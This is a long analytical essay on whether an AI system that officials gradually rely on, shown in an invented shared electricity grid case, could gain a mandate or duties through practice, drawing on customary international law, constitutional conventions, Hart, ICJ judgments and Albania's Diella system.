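# Customary law and constitutional conventions as models for AI mandates that emerge from practice

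## Power and duty without a written source

Customary international law and constitutional conventions are two bodies of rules that nobody enacted. Customary international law, or custom, consists of what states generally do and accept as law. Constitutional conventions are unwritten rules of government that politicians, monarchs and officials treat as binding, and they often determine who actually makes a decision that the written law assigns to someone else. Lawyers have long argued over how such rules arise, why they are binding and what follows when someone breaks them. Those arguments are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because officials can gradually hand decisions to an AI system without deciding that it should govern.

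In an invented case, the grid example, five countries share a strained electricity network. Their grid operators, which keep supply and demand in balance, start using an AI system to advise them on which districts should lose power in a shortage. The advice is good and checking it takes time, so after some years the operators approve the system's allocations without reading them. Over six years, the system has handled about 2,000 shortages, spared hospitals in all but 12, and published its reasons 24 hours before each planned cut. One country objected in the first year. No treaty, statute or contract gives the system the power to allocate cuts, or requires it to spare hospitals or publish its reasons.

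An AI governor is an AI system whose decisions settle public matters in practice, whatever its legal status. The grid system became one by accumulated delegation, as the operators gave up their decisions in many small steps without intending any step to create a governor. Did six years of practice give the system a mandate, meaning accepted authority to decide who loses electricity? Did that practice also create duties to spare hospitals and to publish reasons in advance?

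### Why the two questions have separate answers

The two questions are easy to confuse because the same records are evidence on both, but a mandate can exist without duties. Suppose all five operators accept that a published allocation stands and would consider a rival plan from a ministry improper. They have then accepted the system's authority to decide. They may still regard the sparing of hospitals as a welcome setting that is open to change at the next update, rather than a duty.

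Duties can also exist without a mandate. An army that occupies foreign territory gains no title to it, yet international law requires it to maintain order and safety there. Similarly, the country that objected in the first year can deny that the system has any authority over its consumers, yet insist that as long as the system actually rations their electricity, it must keep the hospitals supplied. A power and the limits on it can also come from different sources. The British crown has legal powers that convention stops it from using as it likes.

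The mandate and the hospital duty also require different evidence. Evidence about the mandate would come from how operators and governments treat an allocation once it is issued, and especially from what happens to an engineer who ignores it. For the hospital duty, the 12 failures are more informative than the 1,988 successes, because any allocation program with a heavy penalty for cutting off a hospital would produce the successes, whether or not anybody thought it owed the hospitals anything. The test is whether the operators demanded an explanation for the 12 failures or logged them as an acceptable error rate of 0.6 percent.

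The two answers could depend on each other if the operators stopped reading the allocations only because the hospitals were safe. The restraint would then be a condition of the mandate, and a system that dropped it would lose its authority as well as its reputation. This is plausible, but the record of 2,000 shortages does not establish it. That would require evidence of why the operators accepted the allocations, and they may never have told anyone, or may each have had a different reason.

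### Law, convention, usage and moral duty

Whether sparing hospitals is a "duty" depends on the kind of duty meant. Here, law means the rules that courts apply as law, whether or not a legislature wrote them. The British jurist A. V. Dicey drew the same line in the 1880s, when he separated the laws of the constitution, which courts enforce, from its conventions, which they do not. His test fits national law better than international law, because an international court can hear a case only against a state that has consented to its jurisdiction. Custom is still law, since states argue about it in legal terms and courts that have jurisdiction apply it. A regular practice becomes custom when it is also accepted as law, and lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*.

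A convention is an unwritten rule that those who run a constitution treat as binding, though courts do not normally enforce it. The Canadian constitutional scholar Peter Hogg observed that some conventions limit how the holder of a legal power may use it, while others (power-shifting conventions) transfer the effective power to another person or institution. Canada's governor-general, for instance, has wide legal powers but by convention exercises nearly all of them on the advice of ministers. An AI mandate that grew out of practice would most easily take this second form. The five operators would keep whatever legal authority they have over the switches, but the system would make the decision.

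Usage is a regular practice that nobody regards as obligatory. Germany holds most federal elections in autumn, but it broke no rule by holding one in February 2025. Usage can be older and more regular than many conventions, so counting instances does not distinguish the two.

A moral duty does not require an established practice. Cutting the power to a ward of patients on ventilators for no good reason would have been wrong on the grid system's first day, before it had six years of records. Practice can add to a moral duty, for example if a hospital has let its backup generators age because its power was never cut. But a good moral argument for sparing hospitals does not show that an unwritten legal or constitutional rule already requires it.

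If an update removes the hospital exemption, the consequences depend on whether the exemption was usage, convention or law. If it was only usage, operators may regret the change but can't call it a breach. If it was a convention, ministers and operators will call the change a breach and press for its reversal, but a hospital that goes to court will probably lose. If it was law, the hospital has a case, provided that a court has jurisdiction and there is someone to sue. In all three situations, the update may also be morally wrong.

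### Habits and rules

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the standard account of how a rule differs from a mere regularity. In Hart's examples, a group may have a habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights and a rule that men take off their hats in church. Most people follow both, but a person who stays home on Saturday has done nothing wrong. If a man keeps his hat on in church, others criticise him and press him to conform. They regard his lapse as a good reason for the criticism, and usually he does too.

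According to Hart, people take the internal point of view towards a rule when they use it as a standard for criticising themselves and others. An observer who does not take this view can still record the regularity in their behaviour and predict it well. In Hart's example of a traffic light, such an observer sees red as a sign that cars will probably stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers treat red as a reason to stop, and they blame those who do not. Hart distinguished the internal point of view from a feeling of compulsion. People can accept a rule out of self-interest or because they inherited it without much thought, and not every member of the group has to accept it.

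On this account, approving allocations without reading them could be a habit or part of a rule. Suppose an engineer at one operator overrides the system and draws up her own list of districts. If her colleagues ask only whether the list worked, they have a habit of relying on the system. If they tell her that the allocation was not hers to change, and she accepts the criticism as justified, they are applying a rule that gives the system authority.

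Hart's second argument also applies to the mandate. He imagined an absolute monarch, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him for years. Rex dies, and his son gives his first order. Nobody can have a habit of obeying the son, because he has never given an order before. If he nevertheless has the right to make law from his first day, that right must come from a rule about whoever holds the office. The same problem arises when a vendor replaces the grid system with a new model, which happens more often than a change of monarch. Operators who had only a habit should go back to reading the allocations, at least for a while, whereas operators who accept a rule will treat the new model's first allocation as settled. Those who accept a rule will also need some view on how much of the system a vendor can replace before the authority lapses, and six years of approving allocations unread doesn't give them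 one.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, pointed out that people can all condemn the same conduct without relying on a shared practice, because each may simply think it wrong. In a postscript published after his death, Hart conceded that his account fits only conventional rules, which each member of a group follows partly because the group generally does. Outrage over the 12 failures would therefore be ambiguous evidence of a rule, since decent people would object to a blacked-out hospital even if no rule existed. The 24-hour notice is a better test, because morality may require some warning but does not specify 24 hours. If the system gave 20 hours' notice and the operators protested that it was four hours short, the most likely explanation would be that practice had created a rule.

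### Delegation to AI in government today

No existing AI system is an AI governor in the full sense. The most prominent candidate, Albania's AI "minister" Diella, has a title that suggests more power than its functions give it. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. In September 2025 two presidential decrees made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Fortune (2025) reported the avatar's first address to parliament that month and the government's promise that it would help tackle corruption in public spending. A later version takes requests in ordinary language, opens the right service and helps to prepare the document. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduced a video message in Diella's name that put the traffic at 20,000 interactions a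 day and described the overhaul of public procurement as still to come. Rama has since announced a companion system for procurement, Gjoni, and promised in remarks carried by Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. In this early stage of accumulated delegation, administrative functions move to the system one after another while people keep the power to check it, a power the grid operators also kept but stopped using.

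Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and reasoned that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The body or official to whom the law gives the power remains responsible for whatever officials do through AI. The court also wanted human oversight and a clear legal framework for such uses. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reported that it wanted the possibility of suspending a system whose data someone may have manipulated.

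If other courts followed this reasoning, the grid system could not acquire a legal mandate by practice, however many shortages it handled. The duties would go to the operators, who would answer even for allocations they had not read. But the reasoning would not rule out a power-shifting convention, which leaves the legal power with its formal holder and governs how the holder uses it. An official who signs whatever the system proposes still holds that power but no longer makes the decision. The main obstacle to such a convention would be the human oversight that the court called for, if anyone enforced it.

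The ruling is also weak authority because the court never examined the merits. It found that the decrees laid down no general rule for it to review and that the deputies lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had widened the case beyond what the deputies had asked. Two dissenters would have decided the merits and thought that a minister has to be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility.

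Rama's position is close to theirs in principle. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported, that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that a legal mandate, a human institution and a name must stand behind every decision with public effect. It may be hard to determine whose name that should be, because a system's builders can shape its output without holding any of the powers it affects. The agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

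The obvious alternative is to delegate power deliberately. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, takes American administrative law as a model for deciding which parts of AI governance people should delegate to AI systems. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must be explicit when it delegates questions of major significance. Agencies must give their true reasons, and they take public comments before making rules. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, with some decisions reserved for people. The grid system already resembles an agency in publishing its reasons. But a legislature can attach conditions to a power when it grants it. The five operators never made such a grant, so any limits on the grid system have to come from the same practice that made it powerful.

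## Whose conduct counts as practice

Only the conduct of certain actors can create custom, so the first question about the grid system's 2,000 shortages is whose conduct they represent. The fullest official guidance is the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Its 16 conclusions and their commentaries were written by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that helps the UN General Assembly codify and develop international law. According to the Commission's *Identification of customary international law*, the General Assembly took note of the conclusions in December 2018 and brought them to the attention of states and others who have to identify custom. The conclusions are not a treaty. Nolte (2019), who sat on the Commission, describes them in *How to Identify Customary International Law?* as a restatement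 of existing law, and also covers the disagreements behind the text.

The Commission requires separate proof that a practice exists and that it is accepted as law. This report discusses practice first because a practice must exist before it can be accepted as law.

### Acts, words and deliberate inaction

Practice includes what states say as well as what they do. The Commission's examples include troop movements, statutes, court judgments and diplomatic protests, and it ranks no form above the others. Any branch of a state can produce practice. In the grid example, the evidence would therefore include more than the switching logs, for example a regulator's order or a minister's answer in parliament. If a ministry calls the allocations advice while the operator treats them as final, that country's practice is inconsistent and may carry less weight.

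Other states must also know of the practice, although it need not be public. The grid system publishes its reasons before each cut, so all five governments can see that it spares hospitals. If it also favoured one government's data centres under an undisclosed setting, six years of doing so would contribute nothing to custom until the other governments found out.

Inaction counts only if it is deliberate. A government engages in practice if it knows a foreign minister is in its capital and decides not to prosecute him, but not if it never learned of the visit. Nolte reports that this condition caused an intense debate. Many states lack the staff to follow every legal development and did not want others to read meaning into their inattention. But states comply with a prohibition by abstaining, and if someone had to prove that most of them deliberated about it, many well-established prohibitions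 would fail that test. The Commission left the word "deliberate" out of the conclusion and put it in the commentary, which also refers to a state being "conscious" of refraining.

This condition affects the mandate and the hospital duty differently. An operator who approves an allocation unread has still acted, and 2,000 such approvals are practice in favour of letting the system decide. But she does not know what is in the allocation, so she has not consciously refrained from changing it, and her approvals are poor evidence of a practice of sparing hospitals. Better evidence would come from officials who read the published reasons, saw that the system had exempted the hospitals, and left the exemption in place.

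### How much practice, and how consistent

Practice must be general, which the Commission takes to mean sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent. Not every state has to take part, and the Commission gives no minimum number, but the participants should include states that had occasion to apply the rule and those it would affect most. To establish a rule on navigation, for instance, one would have to look at the practice of coastal states and of the states where ships are registered.

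Some members of the Commission opposed any mention of "specially affected" states because they thought the idea privileged great powers. The Commission mentioned the idea only in the commentary and added that the term does not refer to relative power. Nolte argues that the idea protects small states, since a great power that involves itself in everything is only generally affected. If one small country in the grid example suffered most of the cuts, a practice that left it out would not be representative, however large the other four were.

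Some time has to pass, because the Commission rejects "instant custom", but there is no minimum duration, and rules on outer space and the sea have sometimes developed quickly. Six years would probably be long enough for a network that has a shortage almost every day.

Consistency is harder to judge, but two decisions of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, show roughly where the threshold lies. The *Asylum Case*, decided in 1950, arose from a failed military rebellion in Peru. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the leader of the party the government blamed, took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia classified him as a political refugee and claimed that, as the state granting asylum, it could make this classification alone and Peru was bound by it. No treaty in force between the two countries gave Colombia that power, so it relied on a regional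 custom of Latin American states.

The Court required Colombia to prove a "constant and uniform usage" from which a rule could emerge, and Colombia could not. According to the United Nations commentary, the Court found that states had exercised asylum in contradictory ways and that their official views had fluctuated. Some had ratified conventions on asylum that others rejected, and political expediency had influenced many of the cases.

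Colombia was in effect claiming a mandate to decide such matters for another country. The Court noted that diplomatic asylum already removes an offender from the jurisdiction of the state where he is, and it would not recognise such an intrusion unless its legal basis was established in each case. A custom that let an outside system black out a country's districts would intrude on that country's authority at least as much, so a court that followed the Asylum judgment would examine the evidence for that custom just as strictly.

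*Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) arose from Nicaragua's suit against the United States over its use of force and its support for armed rebels. States have often broken the rules against force and intervention, but the Court did not require perfect conformity. It required only that states' conduct be generally consistent with the rules, and that states generally treat departures as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule.

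On this standard, sparing hospitals would still count as a consistent practice despite 12 failures in 2,000 shortages. But the Commission counts only instances where the same or a similar issue arose, and a shortage that never threatened a hospital is not evidence of whether the system spares them. If hospitals were at risk in only 60 of the 2,000 shortages, the system failed in one case out of five, and the practice looks much less settled. Interpreting the overall failure rate therefore requires knowing how many of the shortages put hospitals at risk.

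### States, international organisations and others

Conclusion 4, on whose practice counts, was the most debated of the 16. It says that custom arises primarily from the practice of states and, in certain cases, also from the practice of international organisations. The conduct of anyone else, including companies, armed groups, charities and private individuals, does not count as practice.

State conduct covers the conduct of every organ of a state, including local authorities. It also covers the conduct of people and bodies outside the state's organisation if the state's law empowers them to exercise governmental authority. For example, a private firm that runs a prison under statutory powers acts as the state when it disciplines a prisoner, but not when it buys office furniture.

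The Commission uses "international organisations" to mean bodies with their own legal personality that states have set up under international law, usually by treaty. Their practice can contribute to rules on matters within their mandate and to rules that apply specifically to them, such as those on their responsibility for wrongful acts. This is clearest when members have transferred an exclusive power to the organisation, as they have to the European Union in some fields. An organisation's practice carries more weight when the organisation acts directly for its members or with their endorsement, and may carry less when it exceeds its powers.

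A number of governments sharply criticised even this limited role. Nolte thinks that states outside closely integrated organisations feared that their rivals could gain influence by founding an organisation whose practice would count alongside their own. States inside such organisations no longer act separately in the fields they have handed over, so they worried that they would lose their say in making custom there if the organisation's practice did not count.

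The conduct of companies and individuals can still matter indirectly, because it may prompt states to act or may provide a record of what states did. In a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice considered whether people on the Costa Rican bank of a border river had a customary right to fish for subsistence. They had fished there for a very long time, but the Court found it particularly significant that Nicaragua had never denied the right.

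Some scholars argue that anyone bound by custom should have a part in making it. Nolte finds this argument intuitive but unsound. Individuals have duties under the laws of war and international criminal law, yet they do not directly help to create those rules. An AI system could likewise be subject to unwritten rules without helping to make them.

### Where an AI governor would fit

The Commission did not consider AI, so its categories can be applied to an AI governor only by analogy. The most cautious analogy treats the AI as an instrument of the state. If a state-owned grid operator disconnects a district because the AI listed it, the disconnection is the operator's act, just as it would be if the operator had relied on a spreadsheet. The same is true of a private operator that rations electricity under statutory powers. The Albanian Constitutional Court reasoned similarly when it left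 responsibility for Diella's output with the officials who use it.

On this view, the 2,000 allocations are the practice of the five states. Any custom that grew out of them would consist of rights and duties between those states. One state might have a duty to another not to let the shared system cut power to the other's hospitals, and could be held responsible if the system did. The system itself would have no duties under that custom, and it would not gain a mandate under international law, just as a customs officer does not gain a personal right to inspect luggage by doing it for 30 years.

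A shared instrument also makes consistency less informative. If five governments independently choose to spare hospitals, their agreement suggests a reason beyond local convenience. But uniformity is expected when one program makes the choice for all five, so it reveals little about the governments. The practice may still be formally general, but the case for a customary rule then depends mostly on evidence that governments accept the practice as law.

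The analogy to an international organisation is more ambitious. The grid system is not one, because it has no legal personality or founding treaty. But the reason for counting an organisation's practice applies to some extent, because the system now rations electricity in place of the five countries. If its practice counted, the system could help to make rules that apply to itself. For example, by publishing reasons 24 hours before every cut, it could contribute to a duty to keep publishing them.

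The analogy with organisations works less well for the mandate, because an organisation's practice counts when it concerns matters already within its mandate. A system that claims to have acquired authority through practice would be assuming what it has to prove if it cited its own practice as that of an authorised body. The states' conduct would have to establish that authority first. This problem does not affect rules addressed specifically to the system, so by the same analogy the system could acquire a duty to publish reasons before it acquired any mandate.

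The remaining possibility is that the system is an outsider. It would be one if a vendor ran it and sent its allocations to private operators that had no governmental powers and acted only under commercial contracts. Its 2,000 allocations would then create no practice, and further allocations would not change that. Only governments' responses would count, such as a regulator's order to follow the allocations or a protest over a hospital's loss of power. The system's logs could help show what the governments were responding to.

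In the grid example, the instrument analogy fits best, since the operators still approve the allocations and control the switches. But whether the same allocation counts as state practice or private conduct could vary by country. A state agency may run the network in one country, while a private company with no statutory power to ration supply runs it in the neighbouring one.

### Whether a sole governor can have more than habits

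A more basic objection to treating an AI governor's record as the source of a custom is that custom needs more than one participant. States make it by acting, watching one another and responding. If an AI governor has no peers, even its regular decisions are only habits. It, or whoever configures it, can drop them at any time, and no other participant has a practice of its own to set against them.

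Two participants are enough to form a custom, so the objection is wrong to assume that custom needs a community of similar participants. In the leading case, Portugal held the coastal district of Daman in India and the inland enclaves of Dadra and Nagar-Aveli, and travel between them meant crossing Indian territory. In July 1954 a revolt ended Portuguese authority in Dadra, and India suspended all passage. Portugal sued, and India replied that two states were too few to form a local custom. The International Court of Justice (1960) saw no reason why a long practice that two states accept as regulating their relations should not create rights and obligations between them.

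The Court then examined the practice for each kind of traffic. Private persons, civil officials and ordinary goods had crossed freely for more than 125 years, first under British rule and then under India's. Apart from routine checks and some bans, including a general ban on goods in transit during the Second World War, nobody had needed a licence. The Court held that Portugal had a right of passage for this traffic, subject to India's regulation and control.

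The Court found no right of passage for soldiers, armed police or weapons. An Anglo-Portuguese treaty of 1878 barred each side's armed forces from entering the other's territory in India without a formal request, apart from a few agreed purposes. Portugal argued that its forces had crossed 23 times in the 1880s without permission. But when the government of Bombay complained in 1890 about unauthorised crossings, the governor-general of Portuguese India replied that his troops never crossed without permission. Portugal also pointed out that permission had always been granted. The Court thought this irrelevant, because the need for permission implied a power to refuse it, and nothing in the record showed that Britain or India had been obliged to agree. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, the judges upheld civilian passage by 11 votes to 4 but rejected military passage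 by only 8 to 7.

So a sole governor can take part in a custom if another party's conduct also counts. In the grid example, that party could be the five states, which run the switches and can refuse an allocation. But both parties in the Indian case were states, and the judgment does not support replacing one of them with an AI system. The objection also still holds where the governed can only receive decisions. Households that cannot resist or respond when the system cuts their power are not the other party to a practice.

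Some lawyers have doubts about custom on such a small scale, even among states. In the International Law Commission's 2018 debates, one member warned that it could blur the line between custom and treaties. The worry is reasonable, since two parties that both accept a practice as binding come close to having made an unwritten agreement. It matters less for the grid system, because the operators never agreed to be governed, and an agreement that nobody intended to make would be no easier to prove than a custom.

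### The record of the five countries

The distinction between free passage and permission also applies to the mandate. If an allocation takes effect only when an operator approves it, the system's position is like that of the Portuguese soldiers, and 2,000 approvals in a row do not give it a right to the next one. If an allocation takes effect unless someone intervenes, and operators only check that the file has arrived intact, their role is closer to the routine control of civilian travellers, which did not prevent a right from arising. The operators in the grid example approve allocations unread, which could fit either case. The best evidence that approval had become a formality would be a night when nobody was at the desk, the cuts went ahead without approval, and no operator complained afterwards.

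The practice of sparing hospitals is more likely to pass this test. As far as the record shows, no hospital had to ask for its exemption before each shortage, and no operator claimed the power to withhold it. The practice's weakness is its possible failure rate of one in five.

The Indian case also helps with the question of what happens when a model is replaced. Passage continued when India took over from Britain in 1947, and the Court treated the periods before and after independence as one practice. By analogy, practice would not necessarily have to start again with a new model, provided that the model and the operators carried on as before. But India's conduct after independence was part of the evidence, so the old model's record would not automatically carry over to a new model that began to allocate cuts on different principles.

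A custom among five countries has to meet a stricter test than a general one. According to the United Nations commentary, general custom can arise without the participation of every state, but a custom among a few states requires all of them to follow the practice consistently and accept it as law. The country that objected in the first year is therefore a serious problem for the mandate. Its operator approves allocations like the others, but its government has spoken against the system, and in international law a government's position usually outweighs a grid company's routine practice. Unless that government has since changed its position, a customary mandate could cover at most the other four countries.

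The same country could still belong to a custom on hospitals, since it objected to the system's authority and not to the exemption. The mandate might therefore have four members and the hospital rule five. A sixth country that joined the network later would at first belong to neither, because a custom among a few states creates no rights or duties for anyone else. It could not rely on the hospital rule until it had taken part in the practice and accepted it as law.

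## What separates an obligation from a habit

Even if all five countries in the grid example had spared every hospital for six years, they could have done so for reasons unrelated to law. Custom also requires *opinio juris*, their acceptance of the practice as law. Under conclusion 9 of the International Law Commission's text, states must follow the practice "with a sense of legal right or obligation", meaning that they believe customary law requires, permits or forbids the conduct.

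The definition covers rights as well as duties, so it applies to both questions about the grid system. For a customary mandate, governments would have to accept that an allocation takes effect as of right, whether or not they like it. For a hospital duty, they would have to accept that the law forbids them to let the system cut off a hospital.

### Courtesy, convenience and treaties

States almost always roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, but no host thinks the law requires it. The United Nations commentary uses this courtesy to show that even a regular practice does not count towards customary law if states feel free to drop it.

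The Commission also excludes practice that rests solely on convenience or political expediency, so a government that saves money by obeying a rule may still accept the rule as law. Colombia lost its claim in the Asylum case partly on this point, because it could not show that states had granted asylum as a right and that the refugees' home states had respected it as a duty.

Obedience to a treaty is harder to tell apart from *opinio juris*, because a state that obeys a treaty does act from legal obligation. But that obligation comes from the treaty, so the state's conduct is little evidence that the same rule binds states that never joined. Similarly, if each of the five countries has a statute against cutting off hospitals, the operators may be obeying those statutes rather than a custom. Conduct is better evidence of *opinio juris* when a state follows a treaty provision that does not bind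 it and the state has no other obvious reason to do so.

The Commission looks for acceptance both among the states that follow a practice and among those in a position to react to it. Otherwise a state could create a right for itself just by acting with enough conviction. In the grid example, each government is in both positions, because its operator applies the hospital exemption and its suburbs sometimes lose power so that a neighbour's hospital can keep it. To accept the whole rule, a government must not only welcome the exemption for its own hospitals but also accept that the neighbour was entitled to the electricity the suburbs lost.

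Lawyers judge whether a state considers a practice legally required by looking at what officials say and do on its behalf. The clearest evidence is a public statement that the law requires the practice. Diplomatic letters, military manuals and the published opinions of government lawyers can also help, although an opinion counts for little if the government declined to follow it. Statements can also prevent a practice from creating a duty. If the five ministries announced every winter that they were sparing hospitals voluntarily, six years of sparing them might contribute nothing to a customary duty.

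### The dispute over the North Sea seabed

The leading case on the difference between practice and acceptance is the International Court of Justice's *Continental Shelf (Judgment)* (1969), usually known as *North Sea Continental Shelf*. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands were dividing the seabed off their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, which draws the boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the nearest points on the two coasts. But the German coast lies between the other two and bends inwards at nearly a right angle. Neither the German-Danish line nor the German-Dutch line would have enclosed Germany's share by itself, but the two would have met not far out to sea, leaving Germany a rough triangle of seabed and nothing beyond it.

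The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf prescribed equidistance for neighbours that could not agree on a boundary, unless special circumstances justified another line. Germany had signed the Convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands therefore argued, among other things, that equidistance had become custom and bound Germany anyway.

The Court agreed that no other method was as convenient and certain. Any cartographer could draw the line, and competent cartographers would draw practically the same one. But these advantages would exist whether or not the method was obligatory, so they could not prove that it was. The method's history did not prove this either. A committee of hydrographers had recommended it in 1953, and the Court inferred that they were thinking about practical mapmaking, not legal theory.

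As evidence of practice, Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen cases in which states had used equidistance to divide the seabed or planned to. More than half of these states were parties to the Convention or soon became parties, so the Court presumed that they were applying the treaty. It could only speculate about the others' motives, and found "not a shred of evidence" that they thought custom compelled them. Nearly all the boundaries also ran between opposite coasts, where equidistance divides the seabed evenly. This made them weak precedents for neighbours on the same coast, where the method can give one state seabed that lies directly in front of the other.

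Many more examples would not have changed the result. The Court noted that states almost always observe some ceremonies but feel no legal duty to do so. It followed the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which its predecessor considered whether Turkey could prosecute a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas. The earlier court reasoned that even if states had often refrained from such prosecutions, this would not show that they had felt obliged to refrain.

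The Court held that Germany did not have to accept equidistance and that the three states must negotiate on equitable principles. States still use the method widely, according to Sovereign Limits' *The North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. A practice can evidently stay common for decades after a court has held that it is not obligatory.

Operators rely on the grid system much as states relied on equidistance. They approve allocations unread because the advice is good and doing so saves time, and those reasons would hold even if the system had no authority. On the Court's reasoning, 2,000 consistent approvals are therefore poor evidence of a customary mandate. The hospital exemption has a problem more like that of the treaty parties, whose conduct could already be explained by their treaty. Operators may apply the exemption only because it is part of the program they run.

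### The chronological paradox

The Court's definition of *opinio juris* raises a logical problem. If states create a rule by believing that it is already law, the first states to believe it seem to have been wrong. Lawyers and philosophers call this the chronological paradox, the subject of a doctoral dissertation by Levine (2005), *The Chronological Paradox in Customary International Law*. The argument has four steps:

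1. A new customary rule comes into existence only when states follow a practice in the belief that the law already requires it.
2. Until the rule exists, no law requires the practice (assuming that no treaty or other source does).
3. The first states to hold the belief are therefore mistaken.
4. If mistaken beliefs cannot create law, no new customary rule can ever arise.

But new customary rules do arise, so something in the argument must be wrong. In *Addressing the Chronological Paradox of CIL* (customary international law), Marcos gives the example of rich states that donate vaccines to poorer ones during a pandemic until they come to believe that the law requires it. If their belief creates the rule, the rule cannot have caused that belief.

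The French jurist François Gény accepted that the first to believe a practice is obligatory are mistaken. As Marcos describes Gény's view, many states repeat the mistake and come to expect the conduct from one another, and these expectations become an obligation. This avoids the circularity, but Marcos objects that it bases custom on a delusion. It also does not explain how a well-advised government could help start a custom, since its lawyers would tell it that no rule existed yet.

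Another reply changes what the first states have to believe. Lefkowitz (2008), in *(Dis)solving the Chronological Paradox in Customary International Law*, separates the process that creates a customary rule from the process that makes it law. Lefkowitz argues that states create the rule when they come to believe they ought to follow a standard, even if they do not think it is law. The standard becomes law because officials in the international legal system accept a further rule that treats custom as a source of law. Hart called a rule of this kind a rule of recognition.

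On this account, the first believers need not be mistaken, but it is unclear which standards qualify, since a host may also think it ought to roll out the red carpet. Lefkowitz accepts that the rule of recognition does not settle disputes about whether a particular norm is law. *The Precarious Rationality of International Law* makes the more basic objection that accounts relying on officials' converging attitudes risk implying that international law has irrational foundations.

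In a close variant, the first states believe that the practice ought to become law. They are not mistaken about existing law, but they have not yet accepted the practice as law. Anyone who defends this variant must therefore explain how a shared wish, even one that states act on, becomes an obligation.

*Opinio juris* could also be a claim that other states accept or reject. In *The Customary International Law Game*, Norman and Trachtman (2005) understand it as an intention to propose or accept a rule of law. Other states can reject a proposal, but that does not make it false. The history of the continental shelf fits this account well. In 1945 the United States proclaimed that a coastal state has an exclusive right to the shelf off its shores, when jurists still disagreed about who owned it. Other states made similar proclamations, and by 1969 the International Court of Justice regarded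 the right as the most fundamental rule on the subject.

The difficulty is that some states never had a chance to answer the proposal. Scharf (2014) points out in *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* that custom generally binds a new state from its first day, even though that state did not exist when the others accepted the rule.

States may also have different attitudes at different stages. Scharf quotes Hart's description of conduct that people at first think optional, but that becomes habitual and ends up obligatory. Early participants could act for convenience, later ones could claim that everyone should do the same, and the last could correctly believe that a rule exists. But some state still has to be the first to treat the practice as law, and describing the stages does not explain why that state is right.

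Marcos tries to show that the first states to believe a practice was obligatory were right, because they already had an obligation before the customary rule existed. If a state's practice leads others to form legitimate expectations, the principle of good faith obliges that state to continue. Once states generally follow the practice because of such obligations, a customary rule arises that binds the rest too. Marcos acknowledges that the International Court of Justice's ruling in Bolivia's case against Chile over access to the Pacific is a weak point for this argument. The Court found no principle in general international law under which legitimate expectations create obligations. Marcos replies that the obligation is still legal in a broad sense, because good faith is a general principle of law.

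For the grid example, the most useful answer combines claims with stages. The first government to insist that the system must spare hospitals would be proposing a rule, and the proposal would succeed if the other four came to treat it as law. A court examining the matter ten years later would only need to ask whether all five accepted the rule by then. This may be why the Commission, whose conclusions concern how to identify custom, did not address the paradox directly. Marcos criticises the omission, but a judge can usually identify a rule without knowing who first believed in it.

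### Self-interest as a rival explanation

Some critics doubt that *opinio juris* influences states at any stage. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that states follow supposed customs because doing so serves their interests. They sorted the behaviour into four patterns, each of which could produce the hospital exemption.

In a coincidence of interest, each state does what it would have done anyway. Every operator might keep hospitals supplied even if it had no neighbours, because deaths on a ward would ruin its reputation at home. In coercion, a powerful state forces others to comply, as the country with the largest power stations would if it threatened to disconnect anyone who cut off hospitals. In cooperation, two states each give up a short-term gain because they expect each other to do the same in future. In coordination,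 states only need to make the same choice, such as using a single format for listing hospitals, and none of them gains by abandoning it.

Goldsmith and Posner tested the theory on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the law on capturing ships in wartime). They found that most of the supposed rules reflected pure coincidence of interest, and that coercion or repeated dealings between pairs of states best explained the rest. They doubted that cooperation among many states could explain much, because it needs assumptions they considered "usually unrealistic".

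Norman and Trachtman reply that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation among many states under plausible conditions. Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone cheats than if everyone cooperates. A simpler version with invented numbers shows how repetition helps. Suppose each of the five countries gains 3 per shortage when all of them honour the hospital exemption, and 1 when none does. A country that cheats alone, by diverting power from a neighbour's hospital to its own factories, gains 5. If there were only one shortage, each country would do better by cheating.

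Now suppose shortages recur, and the other four abandon the exemption for good once they notice the cheating. The cheat gains an extra 2 once and then loses 2 in every later shortage. Let *d* be the value it places on a gain in the next shortage, as a fraction of the same gain today. Its future losses are worth 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Honouring the exemption is at least as good as cheating if this sum is at least 2, so *d* must be at least 0.5. With a shortage almost every day, any government that cares about next week meets that condition. But if the others take ten shortages to notice, the cheat gains its extra 2 ten times, and *d* must be at least about 0.93.

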